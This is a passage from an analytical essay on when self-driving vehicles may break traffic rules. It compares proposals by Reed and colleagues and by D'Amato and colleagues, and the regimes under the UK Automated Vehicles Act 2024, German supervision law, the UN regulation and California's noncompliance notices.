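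The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) disputed that assumption, saying the software should avoid getting into such situations. A respondent on the other side gave the example of a car that is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. At 79 mph, the most the police tolerance allows on a 70 mph road, the car would gain at most 12 metres in three seconds compared with staying at 70. If it instead braked hard, at 6 m/s², it would fall back 27 metres in the same time and could tuck in behind the lorry it was overtaking. Accelerating makes sense only if the car is already nearly past that lorry or another vehicle is very close behind. The example therefore supports a small exception, but not routinely driving at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

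The question about edging through a crowd arose because people can exploit a car that always stops. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately obstructed driverless minibuses about once every three hours. Charles Fox, who studies these encounters with game theory, argued that a vehicle must pose a small but credible threat of a collision or some other unpleasant consequence. Otherwise, he said, everyone will take priority over it and it will make no progress. Many respondents found the idea of edging through a crowd shocking, and one called it a "crazy question".

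The project went through two more rounds of consultation and received 404 written responses in all, according to the Law Commission. The final joint report, published in January 2022, mainly proposed a new Automated Vehicles Act, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022). It also recommended a forum to consider how road rules should develop and to advise the government, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *summary of law commission recommendations*. The Law Commissions had already encouraged such a forum in 2019, partly to produce guidance on the vague terms in legislation and *The Highway Code*. Developers could take their questions to the forum, but creating it would not in itself settle whether a car may mount the pavement.

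### The case for latitude

In 2020, an expert group published twenty recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles for the European Commission. The fourth is to consider carefully when such vehicles might be allowed to break a traffic rule. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) develops this recommendation into a full argument. Three of the five researchers had been members of the expert group, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

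Their argument starts from the claim that strictly following a rule can sometimes cause more harm than breaking it. The example of the child and the empty pavement shows that such cases exist, but Reed and colleagues give no figures for how often they occur. If Transport Systems Catapult is right, they are very rare, at least for swerving in towns.

Reed and colleagues add that human drivers already have discretion, because the law uses phrases such as "due care" and police let many small breaches go. An automated vehicle records its speed and position continuously, so the authorities could in principle identify every infringement. If they prosecuted each one, automated vehicles would be held to a much stricter standard than people under the same law. This is a good argument against applying the existing rules to automated vehicles unexamined, but it does not show which way to change them,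 and PACTS would welcome machines that keep to limits people ignore.

Reed and colleagues think that writing special rules for machines would fail, because traffic situations vary endlessly and nobody can list in advance every case in which a car should mount the pavement. They examined the replies to the British consultation and informally asked experts they knew for their views on speeding and mounting the kerb. People disagreed even on these fairly simple questions. Some proposed general principles, such as letting a car exceed the limit for no more than 5 or 10 seconds, while others described particular situations.

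The point about endless variety is stronger than the point about disagreement, because people who cannot agree on a rule may not agree on its replacement either. But instead of listing every case, lawmakers can write a general exception, as the 1988 Act does for emergencies. The car then has the difficult task of working out whether it is facing an emergency.

Reed and colleagues argue against relying on software to learn this from examples of good driving. They say that crashes are too rare to supply enough examples, that a system trained this way would not grasp the values behind the behaviour it copied, and that it could not justify its actions in court. The last point was a judgement about the systems of 2021. Newer models can state reasons for their actions, although those reasons may not be what produced the behaviour.

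They conclude that people have to give the car an ethical goal function, which defines good and bad in a form the car can calculate with. The function might score each possible speed by the risk of collision, the road, the weather and what other road users are doing, and the car would choose the speed with the best score. Legislators would define the function after consulting the public and testing it in simulation. An international body could set the framework and each country its own values, so a car would switch functions at a border. Passengers could not change the function. After a crash, the manufacturer could show that the car had acted on values the public had approved.

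The great merit of this proposal is that elected politicians, who answer to the public, would make the value judgements, but those judgements would still be difficult. The researchers report that everyone in the audience at a European conference in 2021 agreed that software should put safety above comfort and travel time. But as Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, told the Law Commissions, the safest vehicle "never leaves the garage". The function for any car that does leave must give some weight to avoiding delay, and people who split evenly over speeding will probably also disagree about how much.

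Another question is when the function should apply. Reed and colleagues consider using it only in exceptional situations, but see problems in defining those situations beforehand. If it applies all the time, every traffic rule could become what Schauer would call a rule of thumb, which the car drops whenever another action scores better. A legislature could prevent this by giving compliance itself a high value, but it would then have to decide what that value should be.

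### A narrower permission

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, reject the idea that a car should calculate what is best for society. They treat driving as a social contract, in which each road user owes the others a duty of care, and they think that American law already contains most of the answers. Under their principles, an automated driving system may set aside a specific provision of the traffic code only if all of these conditions hold:

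- This is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe.
- The system has no way to avoid the collision while obeying the traffic rules.
- It predicts that following the code would cause greater harm.
- The action does not breach the duty of care owed to another road user.

These conditions closely follow the defence of necessity for human drivers, with one deliberate difference. Courts may refuse that defence to a driver who created the danger, but D'Amato and colleagues would have the car avoid the collision even when the car itself caused the danger, and even if the company then loses in court. This seems right, since a pedestrian should not be hit because the software made a mistake two seconds earlier.

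In all other situations the car obeys every explicit rule. Where a rule calls for judgement, for instance by allowing a manoeuvre "when safe to do so", the car may choose the reading that helps traffic move, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. If a developer thinks a clear rule impedes traffic without making anyone safer, she should raise this with the regulator instead of programming the car to ignore it.

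To apply the principles, the planning software surrounds the car with imaginary boundaries. The "duty of care envelope" marks the smallest distance from another road user that counts as reasonable care in the conditions. Inside it is the "collision envelope", which is roughly the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error. A road user entering the duty of care envelope is not necessarily an emergency, and the car must try to restore the distance lawfully. The car may consider an unlawful path only if it predicts a breach of the collision envelope. Before taking that path, it must also predict that it can return to lawful driving, or reach a safe state, by the end of the period it is planning for, which is generally about 10 seconds.

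In one worked example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty and braking cannot prevent a collision, the car may cross the line to go around her. If crossing would bring it too close to an oncoming vehicle, it must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit her.

The second outcome is hard to accept in some versions of the case. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h, the pedestrian is 20 metres away, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It hits her at about 22 km/h. Suppose too that crossing the line would make the oncoming driver brake sharply, with a one in a hundred chance of a crash. A strict duty to each road user forbids the car from imposing that small risk on the driver to spare the pedestrian a certain injury. D'Amato and colleagues reply that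 people have a right not to be used to solve somebody else's emergency, and that their principle keeps a crash from harming more people. Their reply is persuasive when avoiding the pedestrian means hitting a second person, but much less so when it means making a driver brake.

The result depends on how large the envelope is. If reasonable care towards an oncoming driver includes never making her brake hard, the car must hit the pedestrian, but with a smaller envelope it could go round the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too cautious an envelope removes useful options, and they list factors that should affect its size, such as speed and road surface, but give no formula. They are too optimistic when they write that developers only need to translate the principles into engineering requirements, with no "endless philosophical debate", because much of the debate will be about how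 large the envelope should be.

The table compares the two proposals.

| Situation | With a goal function | Under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs out and the pavement is visibly clear | Swerve if this has the lower expected harm | Swerve if braking and lawful steering cannot prevent the collision |
| The same, but a hedge hides part of the pavement | Depends on the estimated chance that someone is there | Stay on the road, because the harm is unknown |
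| An ambulance needs room and the kerb is empty | Probably mount it slowly | Stay off it unless the law has an exception |
| Other traffic is doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone | Depends on the weights | Keep to 30 mph |
| A van blocks the lane beside a solid line, and the code has no exception | Depends on the price of delay | Wait, and ask the regulator to change the rule |

The ambulance is a difficult case for the narrower approach. More respondents to the British consultation supported breaking a rule to make way for an emergency vehicle than for any other reason, but the principles would not allow it without a legal exception because no collision is imminent. The principles would also keep the car behind a van stopped just beyond a blind bend until the software predicted a particular crash, even though the lengthening queue puts people in danger.

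### From one driver's choice to a fleet's policy

A driver who swerves onto the pavement makes one decision under pressure, but if a developer allows swerving, every car with that software will swerve whenever its sensors detect the same conditions. A fault in the software affects the whole fleet, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

Because real emergencies are rare, even infrequent false alarms could make most emergency swerves unnecessary. For example, if a fleet needed to swerve once in ten million miles, and its software wrongly predicted an unavoidable collision twice in that distance, two out of three swerves would endanger people on the pavement for nothing. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they seldom swerve because they wrongly believe a child is in the road. A developer who wants its vehicles to be allowed to break a traffic rule in an emergency should therefore have to show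 how often the software raises false alarms, as well as how well it swerves.

However, a ban on swerving is also a policy that the whole fleet would follow, so every car that could avoid a child only by swerving would hit the child. The Law Commissions cite the legal scholar Rebecca Williams, who warns against automated systems that apply policies so rigidly that they fail to assess the particular case. The Commissions draw a cautious analogy with public officials, who may not commit in advance to how they will use their discretion. The fleet argument is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence for either policy, and does not by itself favour the ban.

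A related objection is that a planned breach is deliberate. PACTS could not see how a manufacturer that had programmed a vehicle to break the law would escape liability after a collision.

Planning a breach can make it safer. The London fire brigade's order on crossing red lights was surely better than leaving each driver to improvise, and a written exception later made such crossings legal. A company can likewise defend a planned breach that it has tested and disclosed. But once it knows the breach will recur, it has time to ask lawmakers for permission, and it has less excuse than a startled driver for relying on a sympathetic prosecutor or jury each time.

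### Who bears the risk and who gains

A car that mounts the pavement usually endangers people outside it rather than its occupants. Disability Equality Scotland polled its members and found that 80 per cent of those who answered (28 people) opposed ever allowing this. One respondent asked whether the car would notice that someone near the kerb could not get out of the way, and pointed out that deaf and blind people might not know that an emergency vehicle was near. The sample is tiny, but it raises a problem that the car cannot solve just by checking that the pavement is empty, because someone who will not see or hear it coming may be about to walk there.

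The fear a car causes also matters, even if the car never hits anyone. Norbury's *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles* sets out PACTS's policy that automated vehicles should comply with traffic laws and make vulnerable road users feel safe. Pedestrians who know that cars may come onto the pavement feel less secure there.

Edging through a crowd does worst on this test. Fox's argument assumes that people respond to the threat by moving, but someone who stays put may be unable to see the car or move quickly. The car would then injure a person whom the threat could never have influenced. Several respondents suggested gentler forms of pressure, such as audible warnings, and one distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and letting the car touch them. A car could creep forward and still stop before any contact.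 People who block a car in a shopping street mostly just delay it, so safety cannot justify injuring them, except perhaps where a crowd is threatening the passengers.

The people at risk also have less say. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 replies to a call for evidence on the safety principles that Britain is preparing for these vehicles. Of the 65 organisations that replied in 2025, seven were developers or manufacturers, eleven were safety or road user groups, and none was a disability group. Reed and colleagues want legislators to base the goal function on inclusive public deliberation, and these figures suggest that an open call for evidence will not be enough to achieve that.

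Companies gain from a broad idea of safety, because a firm that profits from faster trips can nearly always describe speed as keeping up with traffic "for safety". Transport Systems Catapult predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. Fox told the Law Commissions about informal talks with a car maker that was interested in having its vehicles match its assertive, masculine brand when they encountered other road users. But the British developer Wayve said that mounting the pavement to keep traffic flowing fell outside the scope of public safety.

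D'Amato and colleagues deal with this incentive better than Reed and colleagues do. If only an imminent collision can justify a breach, a company gains nothing by breaking rules, whereas under a goal function it would have reason to lobby for delay to be weighted heavily. Either way, someone outside the company has to check the software. Some respondents to the Department for Transport complained that the planned approach relies too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, with too little independent scrutiny. Others objected to using the average human driver as a benchmark because the public expects far more of automated vehicles, a view that makes "a human would have done the same" a poor excuse for a machine's breach.

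Predictability is usually a reason to follow the rules. Reed and colleagues accept that if people expect automated vehicles always to stop at red lights, a car that sometimes doesn't may be driving inconsiderately. But they cite a study by Noah Goodall in which other vehicles struck automated vehicles from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones. Goodall suspects that the way the automated vehicles stopped at junctions contributed. Stopping is normally lawful, so a car can follow every rule and still surprise the driver behind.

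Some respondents defended speeding on safety grounds, arguing that a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it creates a dangerous difference in speed. Zurich, an insurer, noted that safety had improved on the A9, a main road in Scotland, after lorries were allowed to do 50 mph instead of 40. Zurich did not show that the higher limit caused the improvement. The lorries were also not breaking the law, because the government had raised their limit. If 40 mph was too slow for safety, that was a reason to change the rule for everyone.

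### Changing the rule, stopping or asking a person

Changing the rule is often the best answer when developers can foresee the problem. FiveAI, a British software company, called for a digital highway code that would state exactly when a vehicle may cross a centre line to pass an obstruction or mount the pavement. The Law Commissions thought this desirable but extremely difficult, because drivers' common sense and prosecutors' discretion allow many unwritten exceptions. But lawmakers could write the code in stages, beginning with stationary vehicles and ambulances, which every fleet will meet. They could also phase in lower speed limits over a short distance, as one respondent suggested, so that no car has to either brake sharply or speed.

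The RAC Foundation wanted any such debate to cover human drivers as well, and insurers wanted one set of rules for both. Shared rules have a practical advantage because other road users cannot always tell whether a person or a machine is driving. But the same rule may not be equally safe for both if a machine is worse than a person at noticing a child behind a hedge, or better at judging the gap to an oncoming car. A shared exception can still require proof that the particular vehicle can use it safely. Volvo similarly said that a pavement should be in a car's operational design domain only if the car can handle the conflicts that arise there.

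Changing the rules takes time and cannot cover every emergency. A car can often avoid the problem by slowing down earlier. Living Streets Hackney, a group that campaigns for pedestrians, thought that automated vehicles should go slowly enough never to need to mount the pavement. At 20 mph, the car with a half-second reaction and hard braking would stop in about 11 metres, short of the pedestrian at 20 metres. Lower speeds would remove many of the hard cases, though journeys would take somewhat longer. Stopping is less useful when the stationary car is itself the danger, as when it blocks an ambulance in a narrow street.

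The remaining possibility is to ask a person. The Metropolitan Police told the Law Commissions that a vehicle should always obey the law and that any deviation was a matter for the human user who could take over. In a car without such a user, the question would go to a remote agent. Neither can help with the child, who is in front of the car for perhaps a second. They have time to help with the ambulance or the broken-down van, but requests can pile up quickly, as they did during San Francisco's power cut. A person can also be wrong, like the agent in Michigan who misidentified a school bus.

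An agent may well be better than the software at judging whether the lane beyond the van is clear. But she has no more authority than the developer to waive the solid-line rule, so if the traffic code contains no exception, crossing the line is still unlawful even if she approves it.

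## What the law now demands of self-driving vehicles, and who settles disputed cases

Unlike a remote agent elsewhere, a human supervisor in Germany can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle may not choose itself. Great Britain, California and the United Nations leave the decision to other people at other times. The table shows how each regime would treat the broken-down van, still assuming that the traffic code has no exception for passing stationary vehicles.

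| Regime | At the broken-down van | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Crossing the line is an infraction, but rare infractions do not rule out approval | The Secretary of State for Transport, before approval and again after a breach |
| Germany | The vehicle stays where it is and proposes a way past | A human supervisor, on the day |
| UN regulation | The vehicle must obey local traffic law and must not disrupt traffic unreasonably | A national approval authority, before the vehicle goes on the road |
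| California | Waiting is probably lawful, and crossing can lead to a notice to the manufacturer | The Department of Motor Vehicles, afterwards |

### "Safely and legally" in Great Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Secretary of State to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". A vehicle travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

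Parliament therefore did not require vehicles never to break a traffic rule. But a vehicle must pass both parts of the test, so a company cannot excuse frequent infractions by showing that they prevented crashes. The Act sets no figure for acceptable risk, so the Secretary of State has to judge how many infractions are too many.

Once a vehicle is on the road, a single infraction is enough for the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the company's consent. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and, once every 50,000 miles, meets an obstruction it can pass only by breaking a rule. If it always passes, it commits 20 infractions a week. One infraction every 50,000 miles may well be an acceptably low risk, but each is a ground for suspending the whole fleet. The power to act is discretionary, so the company depends on the Secretary of State's restraint.

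Under the Act, a vehicle commits an infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, with a human in control. The written exceptions for human drivers therefore also apply to self-driving vehicles. Under actual British law, a self-driving car may cross the solid line to pass the van if the road is clear, because a human driver may.

The defence of necessity carries over less easily. It depends partly on what the driver believed, and the Act requires everyone to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. The drafters presumably wanted to leave out offences that depend on a guilty mind, since software has none, but their wording also affects this defence. If nobody can show that the imaginary driver feared for a child's life, the defence might always fail. Alternatively, since the prosecution normally has to disprove necessity,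 the defence might succeed whenever the danger was real and the response reasonable. The second reading seems better, because the first would treat a vehicle more harshly than a person who did the same thing. No court can settle the point until there are authorised vehicles.

### Ten principles and no ranking

The Secretary of State must judge safety with "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles, and cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved one. The Department for Transport put a draft out for consultation on 17 June 2026. In shortened form, its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

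1. use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
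10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Principle 1 includes complying with speed limits, signs and road markings, with no exception for emergencies. Principle 3 includes taking "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". In the case of the child who runs into the road beside an empty pavement, the car should stay on the road under Principle 1 but should apparently swerve onto the pavement under Principle 3.

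The draft presents all ten principles as considerations for the Secretary of State and does not rank them, so the first has no more weight than the third. Someone who wanted Principle 1 to prevail could argue that "contextually appropriate" action means appropriate action within the law. An opponent could reply that the phrase is about safety, and that hitting a child to stay off the pavement defeats the purpose of the ban on driving there. Principle 6 would support the opponent, because under it vehicles should seek to minimise harm when safety risks occur. But they should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and people on pavements are such a group.

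The lack of a ranking matters less than it would if the principles were instructions for the car. The Secretary of State would use them to assess whether a vehicle can travel safely, so she can look at how it handles a wide range of situations and weigh an occasional departure from Principle 1 against everything else. The developer has a harder task, because the software needs an answer for the child before anyone has done this weighing. The department also suggests that the regulator could use the principles later, when deciding whether to investigate an incident or issue a sanction. The regulator would then be applying them to a single manoeuvre, and the lack of a ranking would matter a good deal.

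None of the ten principles is about keeping traffic moving. A car that waited behind the van for two hours would still comply with most of them. The Highway Code, which Principle 1 brings in, supports an efficient transport system, but that is a weak basis for telling a company that its cars wait too long.

The department also decided to leave out a principle on explainability, which it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle better. A vehicle could therefore satisfy all ten principles even if it cannot produce an explanation for breaking a rule.

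### The careful and competent driver

The Act requires the principles to aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. The draft sets the level at "equivalent". Careful and competent driving is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had consulted on three possible safety standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and something safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they were divided on which standard to use. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against. Participants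 in six public workshops moderately supported the standard but often found it ambiguous. Some suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

In the same Act, Parliament uses the phrase "careful and competent" to judge both a fleet's overall record and conduct on one occasion. The safety principles concern the level of safety that vehicles achieve. But when a person takes over from the software, her liability for what happens next can depend on whether she drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. A fleet could easily meet the standard for its overall record but not for its conduct on a particular occasion. For example, cars that hardly ever crashed but sometimes drove past stopped school buses might have a better record than careful drivers, although no careful driver would pass a stopped school bus.

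The Department for Transport has chosen to assess self-driving vehicles by how they behave. It rejected numerical targets, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, mainly because British deployments will be too small to provide the data. The objection is sound, because if human drivers had one serious crash in every million miles, a pilot that covered 100,000 miles without one would provide almost no evidence that its vehicles were safer.

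The department does cite Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in America without a human at the wheel. But, as the department accepts, the research covers one operator in another country, and it suggests only that the cars do better than an *average* driver.

Regulators then have to decide which behaviours count. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework examiners use for learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more demanding test for automated lane-keeping that would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. It offers no evidence for this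 inference, which may not hold in rare situations that no examiner thought to test.

The standard does not settle whether such a driver would cross the line. Respondents to the department's earlier call for evidence said that careful and competent drivers obey all road traffic laws, and also that they judge risks in context. Both descriptions are true of good drivers most of the time, but they conflict when a van is in the way. Under Principle 10, data from human drivers should come from people who "follow traffic rules", so a developer could not defend crossing the line by showing that most people cross it.

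### A human supervisor in Germany

German lawmakers addressed the conflict directly in 2021, when they added Section 1e to the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*). Under this section, a driverless vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules by itself within its approved operating area. If it could continue driving only by breaking road traffic law, it must be able to put itself into a minimal risk condition.

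The vehicle then has to suggest possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor, who must be human, and send her enough data to assess the situation. Under section 1f, she evaluates the suggestion and releases the manoeuvre for the vehicle to carry out if she has enough data to judge it and it would not endanger road safety. She can also specify her own manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

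The car would stop at the van, switch on its hazard lights and propose to pass on the left. The supervisor would check the oncoming lane through the car's sensors. If she could see far enough, she could approve the manoeuvre. If a bend hid the oncoming traffic, she would have to leave the car where it was, even if a long queue formed.

The German supervisor decides whether the car may depart from its normal way of following the rules. The Waymo agent had to say whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals, and the software then applied the rule to that fact. The supervisor is much more like a police officer who waves a driver through a red light, except that an officer's instruction clearly outranks the signal.

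A purposive reading of Section 1e, in which the solid-line rule stops applying once the supervisor has released the car, is much more convincing than a strict one. Lawmakers would have had little reason to create a release procedure for this situation if every use of it broke the law. But the section does not state this exception explicitly, so a strict reader could argue that the supervisor only permits the vehicle to move and that crossing the line remains an offence.

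The procedure suits delays better than emergencies because it relies on the vehicle being able to stop and wait for an answer, which is impossible when it is a second from hitting a child. For emergencies, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics. The provisions do not specify whether the system may break a traffic rule to save a life, although letting a child die to avoid driving onto an empty pavement would be hard to reconcile with that priority.

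Human supervision also has the same capacity problem as Waymo's remote agents had in the San Francisco blackout.

### What the UN regulation adds

German lawmakers could write their own rules because approving a vehicle is separate from regulating its use in traffic. Under the EU's approval regulation, published on EUR-Lex, member states remain free to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic.

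The UN regulation on automated driving systems also covers vehicle approval. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. Under the treaty terms quoted by the United Nations (2026), it will enter into force for every member country that has not given notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply it. The Department for Transport expects it to take effect in early 2027.

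The regulation contains few pass-or-fail tests. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring once the vehicle is in use, according to the co-chair of the group that drafted it, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority reviews the argument.

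The UN regulation on automated driving includes both a duty to avoid collisions and a duty to obey traffic law. Two law firms' summaries, Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), list these duties without ranking them.

A parallel draft text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Where a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

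The word "cause" allows a manufacturer to argue that its car did not cause a collision if the car braked in its lane and still hit a child who ran out. The manufacturer cannot make that argument if the car swerved and hit somebody on the pavement. A developer who cares mainly about approval therefore has a reason to keep the car in its lane, even when the pavement is very probably empty. The duty to reduce severity is a reason to swerve, but the quoted wording does not extend it to manoeuvres that break a traffic rule.

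The provision relevant to the van prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 the UK proposed a clarification to the accompanying guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It treats joining a motorway from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting for a gap before a turn as normal interaction that does not breach the requirement, even though each can force other people to adjust their speed. Waiting behind a van resembles waiting for a gap at first, but not after an hour, when the car has passed up many gaps. An approval authority could reasonably ask what the vehicle does next, and waiting for the recovery truck would be a weak answer. But the manufacturer would have to find a lawful alternative, such as turning back or contacting the police, since the duty not to disrupt traffic does not override the duty to obey the line.

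The "competent and careful driver" standard offers little more guidance here than in Britain. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it is a "general concept". Manufacturers should explain how they apply it and account for national differences, and no method is considered better than the others. This flexibility is sensible for a regulation that has to work in dozens of countries, but two manufacturers could reach opposite answers about the van and both have a respectable safety case.

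### California's notices of noncompliance

California allows self-driving vehicles on the road under permits and deals with most disputes afterwards. Until recently, it had no proper way to deal with an ordinary traffic offence by a driverless vehicle. In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped it and found the driver's seat empty. State law required them to issue a citation to a licensed person, so they could not cite anyone.

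Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer of a self-driving vehicle that breaks a traffic rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem or its vehicles keep breaking the rules, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit. The word "ticketed" in the headline is slightly misleading, because a ticket normally means a fine, while the DMV's spokesman describes a process for correcting the vehicle's behaviour.

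The van is a harder case than the U-turn, which nobody suggested made the road safer. If the car crossed the line, an officer could issue a notice, and the manufacturer would have to persuade the DMV that the manoeuvre was justified. If the car waited, it would block traffic, but California's rule against doing so exempts drivers who go slowly because the law requires it, which seems to cover waiting behind a solid line. The manufacturer therefore takes less legal risk if the car waits, even as the queue grows.

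Other parts of the new rules reduce this bias towards waiting. Manufacturers must report immobilised vehicles, system failures and hard braking, so the DMV can see the problems excessive caution causes even if no officer writes a notice. Local emergency officials can order a manufacturer to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. Such an order works like an officer's hand signal to every car at once, although it does not clearly allow a car to cross a solid line to leave.

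The DMV can limit how many vehicles a company operates and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. By early October 2026 it had blocked Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Most freeways have no construction at any given time, so the order is over-inclusive, like a speed limit. It keeps the cars off many miles of road that they might handle well. A narrower order could have banned them only from freeways with active roadworks, but the cars would then have had to identify roadworks reliably, and it was in doubt whether they could. Roadworks also move overnight. A broad rule is easier to defend here than a narrow one, at least until the company can show that it has fixed the fault.

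### From one officer to an agency

An officer who comes across the broken-down van can see the queue and the empty lane. She can wave the self-driving car round, or watch it cross and do nothing. Either way, her decision applies only to that car on that occasion, and usually nobody records it.

A regulator investigating why a self-driving vehicle crossed a line has much better evidence than a traffic officer has about a human driver. The regulator can often tell from the software logs whether the vehicle had checked the road or had failed to detect the line, which an officer could not find out about a driver. The British Secretary of State can also demand documents and require a company to produce its staff for questioning about why a vehicle committed an infraction. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to 14 years if the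 information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

Police officers still have some discretion. Californian police "may" issue a notice, so an officer who thinks the car did the right thing can choose not to. In Britain, the Secretary of State can make regulations requiring police and local councils to report particular kinds of incident, which would reduce that discretion. The vehicles' own records could reduce it further, since an agency that receives them may learn of breaches no officer saw.

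An officer can ignore a driver doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone without setting a precedent. But if an agency knows that every car in a fleet does 33 mph and takes no action, the company will reasonably conclude that 33 mph is acceptable, and its competitors will notice. The agency has then effectively changed the speed limit for these vehicles without the consultation or vote that an open change would involve. To avoid this, it can either enforce the limit strictly, which holds self-driving cars to a harsher rule than human drivers, or publish what it will tolerate. Publishing seems better because pedestrians and other road users could then object.

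The available remedies encourage strict compliance. A British compliance notice can require a company to do whatever will "avoid, or make less likely" similar infractions in future. That is the right remedy for the U-turn, but after a sensible crossing to pass the van, it would make the fleet wait in such cases. The Secretary of State can decline to issue a notice, but the Act gives her no power to declare that a useful breach was lawful. It lets her change or clarify how existing traffic laws apply to the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself, but not how they apply to the car's own driving. If she decides that cars should pass broken-down vans, she has to seek a change in the traffic rules themselves.

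Other British sanctions are closer to civil court remedies. A redress notice can require the company to compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance resulting from an infraction. Queuing drivers would not automatically qualify, because a car that waits lawfully behind a van commits no infraction. They might have a claim if the company had failed to meet a condition of its authorisation, so a condition about blocked lanes would help them more than any of the ten safety principles.

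A motorist pleads necessity in open court, and other drivers can learn from the judgment how the law applies to them. A company first has to persuade the agency that regulates it. British law gives the company rights of appeal and requires the agency to explain its reasons in a compliance notice. But if the agency accepts the company's explanation and issues no notice, it may publish no reasons, and another developer with the same problem will not learn that the argument worked.

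Agencies have a great advantage over officers and courts because they can study many cases together. A regulator with records of several thousand crossings could estimate how often cars would cross solid lines wrongly and how much harm would follow, which a single case cannot show. But cars forbidden to cross produce no such records. Germany may be best placed to get them, because section 1g of its Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data when the technical supervisor intervenes. If supervisors cleared thousands of cars to pass obstructions without a serious conflict, lawmakers would have good evidence for a written exception, which would leave supervisors with fewer decisions to make.

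## Writing traffic rules in formal logic

If lawmakers do write an exception for broken-down vehicles, engineers will have to make the cars apply it. Prakken distinguishes three ways to make a vehicle conform to traffic law:

- Regimentation: engineers build the vehicle so that it cannot misbehave, and check the design before it goes on the road.
- Reasoning: the vehicle's software contains the rules and works out from them what the vehicle may do.
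- Training: the vehicle acquires lawful driving from a large number of examples, and engineers test the result.

Regimentation, which means building a vehicle so that it can't break a rule, works well when the law sets a single measurable requirement. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) mentions British mopeds, which manufacturers have had to fit with speed limiters since 1977. Engineers can't regiment a self-driving car as easily, because they can't predict every situation it will meet. Training handles varied situations better but doesn't guarantee that the car will obey the law.

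Prakken argues that under all three approaches, engineers need the law in a formal language, one exact enough for a program to draw conclusions from it. Whether a car may use a particular lane usually depends on several rules and on which of them takes priority, so an engineer who checks a trained car's choice of lane has to work through the same rules as a car that reasons. At the time, developers often tested their cars against "play books" of scenarios instead. The legal scholars Leenes and Lucivero warned that the version of the law implicit in such scenarios may be incomplete or oversimplified, and that this is hard to check because nobody has written that version down.

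### Keeping right, with exceptions

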